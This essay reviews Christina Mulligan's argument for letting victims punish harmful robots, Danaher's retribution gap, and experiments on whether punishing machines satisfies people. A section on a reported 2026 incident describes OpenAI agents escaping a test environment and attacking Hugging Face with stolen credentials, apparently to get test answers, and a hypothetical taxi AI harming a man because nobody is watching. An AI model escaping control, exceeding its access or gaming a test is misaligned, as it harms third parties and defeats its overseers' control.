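# Christina Mulligan's "Revenge Against Robots" and the debate over punishing machines

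## Mulligan's essay and the idea of a retribution gap

*Revenge against Robots* (2018) is an essay by Christina Mulligan, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, about what the law can do for people whom robots have injured. Lawyers usually ask who should pay for such an injury, but Mulligan asks whether the victim should also be able to take revenge on the robot. She argues that the law could reasonably allow it, because revenge may give victims something that money from a manufacturer cannot. Although she calls the argument "outlandish" and has a prosecutor cross-examine a toaster on the first page, her reasoning is serious, and it bears on a problem that philosophers had been discussing for more than a decade.

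The essay appears on pages 579 to 595 of volume 69 of the *South Carolina Law Review* (2018), in a spring issue mostly about AI and the law. The issue also includes articles on automated drafting, the taxation of robots and the criminal liability of AI agents. Mulligan had posted the essay on the research repository SSRN in 2017, and that October she discussed it at length in *Shutting Down Hal* (2017), an episode of the law podcast Oral Argument.

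Robots are a minor part of Mulligan's work. Her current profile at Brooklyn Law School describes her as a scholar of constitutional law and of property in the digital age, with work on property rights in data and on early translations of the US Constitution. An older profile from the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists "robot punishment" among her recent topics. The 2018 essay remains her only published article on punishing robots. Her curriculum vitae (2026) lists no later article on the subject, but it does list a June 2025 talk with the same title. The programme in Trinity College Dublin's *Symposium Objectives* places that talk on a panel called "Confronting the Abyss" at a one-day meeting on generative AI.

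### The responsibility gap

A person can be responsible for a harm in several ways. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), distinguishes three of them using the case of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver is causally responsible because the driving brought about the injury. The driver is also morally and legally responsible, because he or she had the capacities that make it appropriate to blame a person. Finally, the driver is liable, which here means having to pay compensation and go to jail. In cases involving humans, all three usually occur together.

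A machine that acts on its own can cause harm without having the moral capacities that blame requires, and the people who built it may have neither ordered nor foreseen the act. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in a 2004 article on machines that learn. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the idea to the ethics of war. He argued that the principles of just war require a morally responsible agent behind each decision to kill, and that highly autonomous weapons undermine that requirement.

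Not every machine creates a retribution gap. Danaher uses a measure called autonomous power, meaning how much a machine can do, and in how many settings, without human control. A landmine has very little because it can only detonate, while a self-driving car has a lot. A remotely piloted drone has none, so its pilot remains responsible for whatever it hits.

Compensating victims is a fairly tractable problem. A victim who sues for negligence must usually show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is harder when a machine picks up new behaviour after it leaves the factory. But lawmakers can remove that requirement through strict liability, which makes a company pay without any proof of fault, and a public insurance fund could pay where no company can. Danaher accepts all this, but he is interested in the problem that remains after the victim has been paid.

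### Danaher's argument

Danaher thinks that a wish for retribution remains, meaning a wish to see wrongdoers punished because they deserve it and in proportion to their guilt. He sets out his argument in six numbered lines. The first says that when an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look for someone to blame in this retributive way, either the agent or whoever answers for it, and that many philosophers think they are right to. He offers three kinds of evidence. People tend to see agency even where there is none. They punish in every known society, and in experiments they do so at their own expense. When they punish, they follow desert more closely than deterrence, even if they say they favour deterrence. Danaher takes this last finding from the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, and it is a problem for Mulligan's argument.

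Danaher's second line is that robots will cause more and more harm of this kind as they take over more of the world's work, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaces. His example is a robot that killed a worker at a German car plant in 2015. He infers the third line from the first two: people will come to aim retributive blame at robots or at the people behind them.

The argument depends mostly on line four, which says that neither the robots nor their makers will be fit targets for blame. Culpability for a crime normally requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Danaher doubts that a robot has beliefs and intentions of the relevant sort, and adds that even a robot with a humanlike mental architecture might be insensitive to moral reasons. The makers neither intended nor recklessly ignored behaviour that the machine learned by itself. Some blame may still fall on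 them, but it would be spread over a large team and too slight to be proportionate to a death. Danaher claims only that fitting blame will be hard to find as robots gain autonomous power, not that blame will never be fitting.

The conclusion is in the last two lines. If people look for a deserving target and find none, there is a retribution gap, so the spread of robots will produce such a gap.

A strict retributivist might object that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so it is hard to see what is missing. Danaher grants this, but his gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he thinks it matters because of how people may respond to it. One danger is scapegoating. Courts might stretch doctrines such as gross negligence to reach programmers who did little wrong, or a company that did deserve blame might design its robots to attract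 the blame instead. Another danger is damage to the rule of law. Danaher cites the legal theorist Paul Robinson, who holds that people lose trust in courts that depart too far from shared intuitions of justice, and may then seek justice themselves. Whether the third consequence is a danger depends on one's view of retribution. Harm without anyone to blame could weaken the habit of retribution itself, which Danaher calls a great opportunity for those who want criminal justice to aim at reducing harm.

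### Mulligan's argument in five steps

Mulligan begins with a human driver. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, aims to "make victims whole", which in practice means paying them. She asks the reader to imagine a society in which a pedestrian hit by a car applies to a government body or a private charity for compensation instead of suing. The money comes quickly and is at least as much as a court would have awarded. The driver faces no consequences, not even a higher insurance premium, and perhaps never thinks about the pedestrian again. Mulligan expects readers who picture themselves as the pedestrian to feel "a nagging frustration", even though they have been fully compensated.

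One could call that frustration a wish for revenge, which Mulligan distinguishes from retribution. Retribution concerns what the wrongdoer deserves, while revenge also involves a personal desire on the victim's part. She treats revenge as a means to satisfaction, which she defines as restoring the social standing and the balance of power between wrongdoer and victim, so that the victim, the wrongdoer or other people see the non-economic injury as put right. The wrongdoer's suffering can achieve this, but so can an apology or a court's public finding, which is why some plaintiffs sue for a token sum. Her example is the singer Taylor Swift, who won a symbolic one dollar from a DJ in a groping case in 2017. Duels also provided satisfaction, often without bloodshed and without settling who had been in the wrong.

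With that in place she replaces the driver with a self-driving car. Mulligan does not number her steps, but her argument needs five.

1. *People direct anger at the machine.* She points to a Kentucky man who shot down a drone over his house, and to the film *Office Space*, in which office workers take a baseball bat to a printer. She expects such anger to be stronger toward robots that seem social and act on their own.
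2. *Punishing the machine gives the victim satisfaction.* Revenge seems to satisfy best when the wrongdoer grasps why it is happening. A robot may be unable to show that it does, so Mulligan wants an authority or the public to recognise the punishment formally.
3. *The machine is the cause.* Suppose that one gardening robot, out of many of the same model, starts breaking windows, and nobody can explain why. Its makers could not reasonably have foreseen this, so Mulligan names the robot as the proximate cause, the cause close and foreseeable enough for the law to attach liability to it.
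4. *Its lack of guilt is no bar.* Either a robot is as blameworthy as a human being, or it is like a rock, which deserves neither good treatment nor bad. On neither view does its moral status give a reason to spare it.
5. *The law can supply a remedy.* Courts could take the robot from its owner, much as they sometimes order the destruction of a dangerous dog. Mulligan's favourite model is noxal surrender, an early medieval practice of handing the animal or object that did the damage to the victim or the victim's family.

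Mulligan limits her argument to robots without conscious experience. She leaves aside androids like Data in *Star Trek*, which would have rights.

Step two gives the reason for punishing robots. Steps three and four answer objections, and step five shows that punishing robots is feasible. Mulligan seems aware that her case depends on step two, since she claims only that we should punish robots if doing so turns out to benefit people psychologically in the right way after an injury.

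The pedestrian example only partly supports Mulligan's argument. It shows that compensation and satisfaction are different goods. But the story is frustrating because a person did harm, went unpunished and forgot about it, and a self-driving car has no conscience or private life to return to. Other evidence is needed to establish whether a victim would feel the same frustration toward a car, and whether wrecking the car would relieve it.

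### A wish to meet or a wish to manage

None of the essay's 52 footnotes cites Danaher, Matthias or Sparrow, although Danaher's article had been in print for more than a year when the essay appeared. Danaher and Mulligan seem to have come to the same problem separately, he from the theory of criminal punishment and she from tort law. Both expect people to want more than money after a machine harms them. Danaher thinks nothing can properly satisfy that desire, while Mulligan proposes a way to satisfy it.

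Danaher and Mulligan disagree so sharply because they differ on what victims want. Danaher thinks victims want a guilty party to get what he deserves, and no robot qualifies, while Mulligan thinks they want to regain their standing. If she is right, the target's guilt matters much less, and the fourth line of Danaher's argument, whether or not it is true, no longer rules out punishing the robot as a remedy.

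Danaher had considered something close to her proposal. He recalls a scene in the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a tree branch, and asks whether people might close the retribution gap in the same spirit, by treating robots as if they were human and punishing them. He allows that this could work if all that matters is fulfilling the desire for retribution. But he objects that people would be tricking themselves into believing they had found a deserving target, and that manufacturers would gain a motive to build robots that draw blame away from the company. Mulligan's essay ends with a similar scene, in which an injured person with a court order is "quite justified" in attacking a robot with a baseball bat in an empty field.

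Mulligan can answer the charge of self-deception with step three. The robot did cause the harm, so anger at it is no more confused than anger at a dog that bites the mailman. This is a partial answer, though a retributivist will say that causing harm is different from deserving punishment. She has no comparable answer on manufacturers. She would let the law make them pay, but she does not consider that a company might welcome a public ceremony in which its product takes the blame.

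Part of the dispute is factual. Danaher suspects that people who blame a robot will be left unsatisfied, and the research he cites on desert suggests a reason. If people punish according to guilt, punishing a target they know to be guiltless may not satisfy them. A survey by Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, offers some support, since participants wanted to punish machines but doubted that it would achieve retribution. Mulligan could reply that satisfaction in her sense is not retribution. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch grant that punishing AI could have benefits, but they oppose it because of its drawbacks.

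### Who has cited the essay

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, a paper about medical AI, quote Mulligan's remark that on a thin definition of free will a robot is as blameworthy as a human. They reply that moral agency also requires self-awareness, which machines lack. This answers only half of step four, because Mulligan also sees no reason not to punish the robot if it is like a rock. They also assert that nobody would feel that the AI system is responsible for a harm, which contradicts her first step.

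Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, take up Mulligan's central idea, that punishment is partly for the satisfaction of the person wronged. They coin the term "satisfaction gap" for the shortfall when legal punishment after AI harm fails to meet public expectations. In places they state her claims more strongly than she did. Mulligan wrote that victims "cannot necessarily choose" where their satisfaction comes from, but Ungless and colleagues at one point drop the "necessarily" and cite her for the claim that people cannot choose to be satisfied by seeing the developer punished in place of the AI. They also write as if punishing the AI would restore a victim's confidence and autonomy, while she said only that it may. They cannot readily see her remedies, which she designed for robots, working on software without a body, though one of her milder suggestions,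 erasing the robot's memory and making it learn again, does not require one.

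## Do people want to punish machines, and does it satisfy them?

The first two steps of Mulligan's argument are the psychological claims that people want to punish machines and that doing so satisfies them. People might badly want to see a machine punished, though, and feel no better afterwards. Most of the experiments measure whether people want the punishment, but her argument depends more on whether it satisfies them.

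### The evidence in Mulligan's essay

Mulligan bases her argument on an incident, a film and research on a related emotion. She cites no experiment in which a person took revenge on a robot.

The press nicknamed the gunman in the Kentucky drone shooting the "drone slayer." Mulligan takes the shooting to illustrate an instinct to go after the offending object instead of, or as well as, the people responsible for it. But the drone had a pilot, who later sued, so shooting it down was also a way to hit back at a person and to get rid of the drone. The printer scene in *Office Space* is comic fiction, and the office workers have human bosses to resent.

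In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) recall that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection to the accident. Their anger fell on cars that had hit nobody, so it looks more like hostility to a technology or a company than revenge on a wrongdoer.

Mulligan reasons that if people can pity a machine they know feels nothing, they can presumably feel vengeful toward one too. Drawing on the robot ethics researcher Kate Darling, she describes soldiers who name their robots, give them battlefield promotions and grieve when they "die". In one test, a mine-clearing robot lost a leg each time it stepped on a mine and kept dragging itself forward, until the colonel in charge stopped the exercise as inhumane. The analogy between pity and vengefulness is plausible and has some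 later support. In *When your boss is a robot*, Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) found that workers were more spiteful toward robot supervisors that seemed more human.

Pity is a problem for her second step, though, because a person who feels sorry for a robot may not enjoy hitting it with a baseball bat. Mulligan herself raises a different worry, that punishing a robot might do little or nothing for people who fully accept that robots feel nothing, but she leaves the question open.

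### What makes revenge satisfying

Revenge can disappoint people even when its target is human. Mulligan cites a 2008 paper by Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues, who found that revenge can have the opposite emotional effect to the one people expect. Punishing someone can prolong the bad feeling by keeping the avenger thinking about the offender. She contrasts this with a 2011 study by Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues, in which revenge satisfied people when the offender suffered and also recognised that the suffering resulted from what they had done.

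*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes work by Funk and colleagues, who found that people expect punishment to satisfy them more if the offender will respond to it, and that an actual response also affects their satisfaction. In a working paper for the research network CESifo, Molnar and co-authors found that people who would otherwise punish harshly will choose a milder punishment if they can tell the offender the reason for it. The researchers found very little evidence that people merely want offenders to suffer, and a wish to improve the offender's future behaviour could not explain the preference either.

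If revenge satisfies because the wrongdoer understands why they are being punished, a machine is a poor target. Mulligan therefore wants public recognition to substitute for the machine's missing understanding, and she has some grounds for thinking this could work. Victims who tell their stories in court tend to feel better about the outcome, even though they often receive less money than victims who participate less. After a quarrel, people whose opponent won't concede try to persuade their mutual friends that they were right. In both cases, third parties confirm that the victim was in the right.

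But all these examples involve a human wrongdoer, who has some standing to lose. It is less clear what a victim regains relative to a gardening robot. It is also unclear what the violence adds. If the public verdict provides the satisfaction, a court could announce that the robot was at fault and leave it intact. Mulligan thinks the verdict and the violence work best together, because the victim gains control of the robot and the legal act of handing it over sends a social signal. An experimenter could test this by comparing a verdict alone with a verdict followed by destruction.

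### How much people want machines punished

For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima and colleagues recruited 3,315 US residents online. Each read a short case from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm, either under supervision or acting alone. On a four-point scale that apparently ran from 0 to 3, participants gave machines an average punishment of 1.42 and humans 2.41. They wanted more punishment for agents that acted alone than for supervised ones, and treated robots and AI programs without a body much the same. A replication with 244 people, chosen to match the US population, supported the findings.

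Answers varied widely around the average of 1.42. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.28 for machines and 0.82 for humans. Answers spread evenly over the four points would have had a standard deviation of about 1.12, so the answers about machines must have clustered toward the ends, with some people wanting no punishment and others a great deal.

Lima and colleagues also asked what punishing a machine would achieve. On a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement, retribution scored −0.89 and deterrence −0.75. Reform scored 0.55, since people thought a machine could learn from its wrongs. Yet reform does not seem to be why they wanted punishment. Belief in reform did not correlate with how much punishment they chose, while people who believed more strongly in deterrence or retribution punished more. Participants in the machine groups answered these questions before reading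 their case, and those in the human group never answered them, which may have affected the comparison between the two.

Lima and colleagues cite Mulligan for the idea of satisfaction, but they did not include it among the three standard purposes they asked about, so people may have wanted something those purposes leave out. The results are equally consistent with an impulse that people cannot justify when asked.

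*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) uses a case from Sparrow's article on autonomous weapons. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Half the versions had a human pilot and half an AI system called EMEX2. The final sample was 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the human or the AI did it. They held the human pilot much more morally responsible than the machine, but the machine still scored above the midpoint of the seven-point scale overall. In Japan its score did not differ reliably from the midpoint. Participants had already rated causal responsibility separately, so they probably meant more than that the machine had caused the deaths. But the study measured responsibility, and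 a person can hold a machine responsible without wanting it punished.

Mulligan's expectation that people will be angrier at machines that seem to act on their own has modest support. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) described accidents, such as a metal rod impaling a car worker's shoulder, in identical words except that they called the culprit either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". Across their first two experiments, with 145 and 143 people, participants blamed the robot more, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They also credited it with more agency, meaning abilities such as planning and self-control, which seemed to account for at least part of the extra blame. They did not think that it felt any more than the machine did. The effect is small, and one of the three items in the blame score measured only whether people thought the robot caused the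 accident. In a third experiment, people blamed a more sophisticated military robot more than a simpler one for a civilian's death.

These participants all read about a machine on a screen. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (2021), Lee, Ruijten and colleagues also had people meet one in person. A small humanoid robot told participants that it had seen a runaway train carrying four miners and had failed to divert it onto a track where it would have killed one miner. The robot either just stated the facts or also lowered its head and said that it felt guilty and ashamed. Two online studies, with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, used videos of the robot, and in a third study 106 people met it in a laboratory. Lee and colleagues concluded that people may punish, but do not blame, a robot they see online, and that they do neither when they meet it in person.

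Their data support a weaker claim. On a scale from 1 to 7, online participants rated the punishment the robot deserved at an average of only 2.64 in the American study and 2.18 in the Dutch one, and the averages for blame were a little higher. Lee and colleagues based their conclusion on statistical models that tested whether the mind people saw in the robot predicted their answers. The models were significant for punishment but not for blame online, and for neither in the laboratory. The laboratory study therefore failed to find a link, but it doesn't show that people wanted to punish less, since Lee and colleagues give no average for punishment there. They suggest that people may follow social norms more closely in person, such as the norm against destroying an experimenter's property. In an exploratory laboratory result that fits Mulligan's picture, participants whose anger and disgust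 had risen more during the session also wanted more punishment.

Mulligan's claim is about victims, and none of these people had lost anything because of the machine. An experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, which Ungless and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing her claim. When a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money, they would give up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's. This looks a lot like revenge, although the participants later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

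*Social preferences toward humans and machines* reports an online experiment with 1,198 people, in which participants reciprocated much more strongly toward a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. The experiment did not study punishment, but it raises the possibility that people who retaliate against a computer are partly targeting whoever they imagine behind it, as the man in Kentucky may have been.

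### How people feel afterwards

*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) tests Mulligan's second step most directly. Yam (2026) lists the paper as a registered report in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, a format in which the journal reviews the research plan before the researchers collect data. In a pilot study, people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them accordingly. In the first main study, people felt less "justice satisfaction" after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Two further studies replicated only some of these findings. Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines does not "consistently" restore a sense of justice relative to punishing humans.

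People again want to punish the machine, but at least some of the time this satisfies them less than punishing a human. This weakens Mulligan's case, though less than it may seem, because people may still get some satisfaction from punishing a machine. The victim of an autonomous car also has no driver to punish, so the options are to punish the car, penalise the company, or just take the compensation.

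None of the studies cited here compares how satisfied people are after each of these, though some ask what different parties deserve. Lima and colleagues found that people also wanted to punish others connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer and supervisor. In a study of self-driving cars by Waytz and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues discuss, the questions about blame included whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". These answers don't show what would satisfy people, since a person can think a company deserves a fine and get no satisfaction when it pays.

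A proper test would start with participants who have lost something to a machine. All of them would receive compensation. One group would receive nothing more, a second would also see the company penalised, and a third would also see an authority publicly condemn and destroy the machine. If destroying the machine satisfied people more than compensation alone, Mulligan's case would hold even if punishing a human satisfied them even more. If penalising the company worked just as well, there would be little need to destroy the machine. If people felt worse after the destruction, as Carlsmith's work suggests they might, her argument would fail by its own standard. By satisfaction Mulligan means the recovery of standing and power, so the experimenter would have to measure that rather than a sense that justice has been done, which is close to it but not identical.

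In their fourth study, Eng and Yam tested two possible explanations for why punishing a machine leaves people dissatisfied, one based on communication and the other on retribution. If the problem is communication, people are dissatisfied because the machine cannot understand the message. Mulligan's public ceremony might then help by giving the message another audience, and so might a machine that could convincingly acknowledge what it had done. If the problem is retribution, people are dissatisfied because the machine cannot get what a guilty person deserves, and a bigger audience would not obviously help. This second explanation is close to Danaher's view that nothing can properly fill the retribution gap.

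Ungless and colleagues had called for research of this kind a year earlier. Their "satisfaction gap" makes Mulligan's central idea measurable, and they want experiments that vary the severity of the harm and the form of the punishment. They point out that people might not see deleting a program as punishment, given evidence that people do not see being switched off as inherently harmful. They also expect what people say on reflection to conflict with what they do on impulse, as it did for the participants who fined a computer. Even if a court did punish an AI system, a gap could arise if people thought the court had tried the wrong entity, and the right one is hard to identify when software exists in many copies and versions.

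Eng and Yam come closest to an answer so far, but they compare machines with humans, whereas the satisfaction gap is between what the law does and what people expect it to do. None of the studies cited here measures that gap.

### Whether blaming the machine excuses people

Eng and Yam also explored whether people left dissatisfied by punishing a machine would take out their aggression on innocent bystanders, much as the Arizonans did on the passengers. Danaher has the opposite worry about scapegoating, that a machine may draw blame away from a guilty person who should bear it.

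Kneer and Christen report that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but this holds only when a general who sends a machine is compared with a human pilot who drops the bomb himself. Participants held the general more responsible for sending a machine than for sending a human pilot. The average of the ratings for general and pilot was about the same whether the pilot was a human or a machine. Participants seem to have shifted to the general some of the responsibility they did not assign to the machine. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book by Hidalgo and colleagues, also reports that delegating to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command. In Dawtry and Callan's first experiment, people blamed the safety manager equally whether the accident involved a robot or an ordinary machine.

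The best evidence that delegating to a machine can serve as an excuse comes from an experiment with real money by Feier and colleagues. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm made mistakes at the same rate as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to 40 units, with ten units worth one euro.

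When things went badly, people who had relied on their own work received an average of 8.53 units, and people who had delegated to the algorithm received 12.96. In the group with human delegates, people who had relied on their own work received 7.29 and those who had delegated received 8.26, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Feier and colleagues infer that machines can help people escape punishment.

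All four averages are rewards, so "escaping punishment" here means getting a larger tip after a failure. The advantage of delegating to the algorithm was about 44 cents and only just reached statistical significance. Feier and colleagues tested each group separately and did not test whether the advantage was reliably larger with the algorithm than with a human delegate. Participants also had no way to punish the algorithm. The result therefore shows some leniency toward people who delegate to machines, but does not establish whether the blame shifted to the machine or disappeared.

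Delegating to a machine can soften the punishment, but the decision-makers did not take much advantage of this. Of the 73 people who could delegate to the algorithm, 41 did so, compared with 35 of the 76 who could delegate to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of mistakes people thought they had made in the puzzles did predict whether they delegated. Feier and colleagues warn that others may behave differently once the softening effect is widely known.

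## Can a machine be the cause of harm and deserve blame?

Even if punishing a machine satisfies people, it could be a mistake, either because the machine did not really cause the harm or because a machine cannot be guilty. Mulligan answers these objections in her third and fourth steps.

### The gardening robot

Mulligan does not think the machine is always the cause. She expects people to blame the manufacturer if a part breaks, and the software developer if a simple device has an obvious mistake in its code. She would also blame the developer or manufacturer when many similar devices make the same error, even if nobody can explain the error. She compares this to the legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence from the nature of the accident.

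Mulligan designs her example of the window-breaking gardening robot to fall outside all these cases. The robot learns new behaviour using an algorithm too complex for its designers to explain, and a few broken windows may not justify a full investigation. Since no other unit misbehaves, she infers that the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the damage. A series of experiences after it left the factory must also have led the robot to break windows, and she counts these as intervening causes.

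The makers' work is one of thousands of things without which the windows would not have broken, and the law treats only some of these as proximate causes. Mulligan thinks the makers' contribution is too remote to qualify and that the robot is the proximate cause. Any other answer, she writes, "tortures the meaning of 'proximate cause.'" She compares the robot to an animal. Training influences what a dog does, but people still reasonably see the dog as the cause of its own actions.

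### What the makers could foresee

A company that sells thousands of learning robots can foresee that a few will learn something harmful, even though nobody could have predicted that this robot would break these windows. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. The robot's experiences are also a weak intervening cause, because the company designed it to change in response to them. If the company cannot explain what its product does, it has, if anything, more reason to expect surprises.

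Even if Mulligan is right about the makers, the robot isn't necessarily the proximate cause, because some accidents have no cause to which the law attaches liability. Her claim is stronger as a point about ordinary causation. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), a paper on who should answer for autonomous systems, Goetze agrees that the system is the most significant cause of the harm but opposes blaming it.

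The comparison with animals partly weakens Mulligan's argument. Goetze points out that the law sometimes holds people strictly liable for damage done by their livestock or pets, so a person can be legally responsible for harm that an animal caused. Mulligan accepts that the law could make companies pay for harm done by robots in the same way, but she doubts that victims can simply redirect their anger to whomever the law chooses. Yet people bitten by a dog are often angry at its owner as well as the dog.

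Goetze gives the example of a child who pours hot gravy onto a cousin's lap at a family dinner. Even if the parents are not to blame, we expect them to apologise and help clean up, and we think less of them if they only scold the child. Goetze argues that developers have a similar duty to take responsibility for their systems. Mulligan counts apologies among the things that satisfy victims, so there might be less need to destroy a robot if its developer took responsibility in this way.

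### Too many responsible people

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that AI leaves a responsibility gap. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and move on. He owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement, an obligation Kiener calls strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault and could not have foreseen the particular accident.

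Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed its software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The same can apply to testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. There are too many to hold everyone answerable, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that this injustice disappears if someone volunteers to take responsibility.

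Kiener finds so many people responsible because he asks only that they explain themselves, which is much less than being blameworthy. A critic can therefore say that there is still a gap in blame. Kiener replies that the critic must show why anyone needs blame once people are answering for what happened. Mulligan might point out that money alone leaves her pedestrian frustrated, but that frustration comes from the driver simply walking away, which a duty to answer would prevent. Kiener also thinks that the right to demand an answer gives the victim the upper hand, which is close to what Mulligan means by satisfaction. The people whose windows the robot broke could demand an answer from the company without anyone blaming a machine.

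### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face believes they were seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI says its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

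California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, names OpenAI rather than the machines as the cause of what happened, and sued the company on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), he calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could be destructive, deliberately left out safeguards during testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Mulligan infers from a machine's unpredictability that its makers could not have foreseen the harm, but Bonta argues that OpenAI should have foreseen harm because it knew its models were unpredictable.

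Bonta has yet to prove these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

The case doesn't refute Mulligan, because hundreds of agents misbehaved together, and her rule about similar devices already points to the developer. But it suggests that her argument covers few cases. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Each incident makes the next easier to foresee, so the machine is a plausible proximate cause only while its misbehaviour is new.

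The court may never decide whether the agents were the proximate cause, because California is suing over unfair business practices and public nuisance, not over Hugging Face's losses. The state is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, all against OpenAI.

### The argument from free will

A machine that causes harm may not be guilty of anything. Many people think wrongdoers deserve blame because they could have acted otherwise, but Mulligan doubts that this idea is clear enough for the law to rely on. A ball thrown at a wall at the same angle always bounces off the same way, and a brain may just be a more complex arrangement of small moving objects. Philosophers and theologians have proposed ways to save free will, but the question remains unsettled.

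Mulligan therefore considers a less demanding account of free action, on which an agent acts freely if nothing external forced it to act and it did what it "intended". This account applies almost equally to humans, many animals and autonomous robots, so a robot would be as blameworthy as a human. Someone might object that a blameworthy agent must also understand what it did. Mulligan replies that a robot might be able to recall and describe its actions, while humans often cannot explain theirs. She thinks that saying understanding requires consciousness only raises another unsolved problem.

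Mulligan's argument does not depend on the thin account. If a robot is not blameworthy, she instead compares it to a rock, which is neither deserving nor undeserving.

Mulligan's thin account counts too many agents as blameworthy. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage but is not morally responsible, because a three-year-old cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles. On the thin account, a child who smashed the plate on purpose would be as blameworthy as an adult.

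Philosophers have richer accounts of responsibility that do not depend on whether the world is deterministic. Goetze describes one by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which agents are responsible for an action only if it comes from their own psychological mechanisms and those mechanisms respond to moral reasons. *Moral zombies* (2021) likewise bases moral responsibility on self-governance and responsiveness to reasons. Mulligan moves from a freedom that nobody can define to a very minimal one, and skips the accounts that best explain why we blame adults and not toddlers.

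The thin account also fits badly with the gardening robot. It requires that the robot did what it intended, but Mulligan's third step relies on nobody being able to explain why the robot broke the windows. Without an explanation, we cannot tell whether the robot was aiming at the windows or mistook the glass for a hedge because of a faulty sensor.

Verdicchio and Perin, who offer another of the richer accounts, require that the agent be self-aware and that moral and legal rules can motivate it. They base this second requirement on the purpose of punishment. Sanctions motivate people to obey the law only if society sees those sanctions as expressing blame, and Verdicchio and Perin think a sanction against a machine would not express blame.

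### Between a person and a rock

Verdicchio and Perin add a third option to Mulligan's two. They describe AI systems as "dangerous agents lacking morality" and compare them to offenders whose severe mental illness makes them dangerous but not responsible. The law can restrain such people without blaming them. Verdicchio and Perin would let the authorities suspend, reprogram or even destroy a machine to prevent further harm, but not for revenge.

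A machine might also be blameworthy without deserving punishment. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. Tesber finds a man lying in a narrow lane and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. We would call a human driver ruthless for doing this. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber also shows a lack of good will, because it has no desire to do what is right, and that it is therefore fitting to disapprove of it. But they stress that this kind of blame does not imply deserving punishment, whereas Mulligan's first option assumes that blame and deserved punishment go together.

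*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite, that AI systems only exercise authority people have delegated to them, so responsibility belongs to those who delegate that authority and those who design the systems. This conclusion follows largely from the paper's definition of moral agency, which requires intention, an understanding of norms and accountability. Delegation also seems an odd description of what OpenAI's agents did, since nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face.

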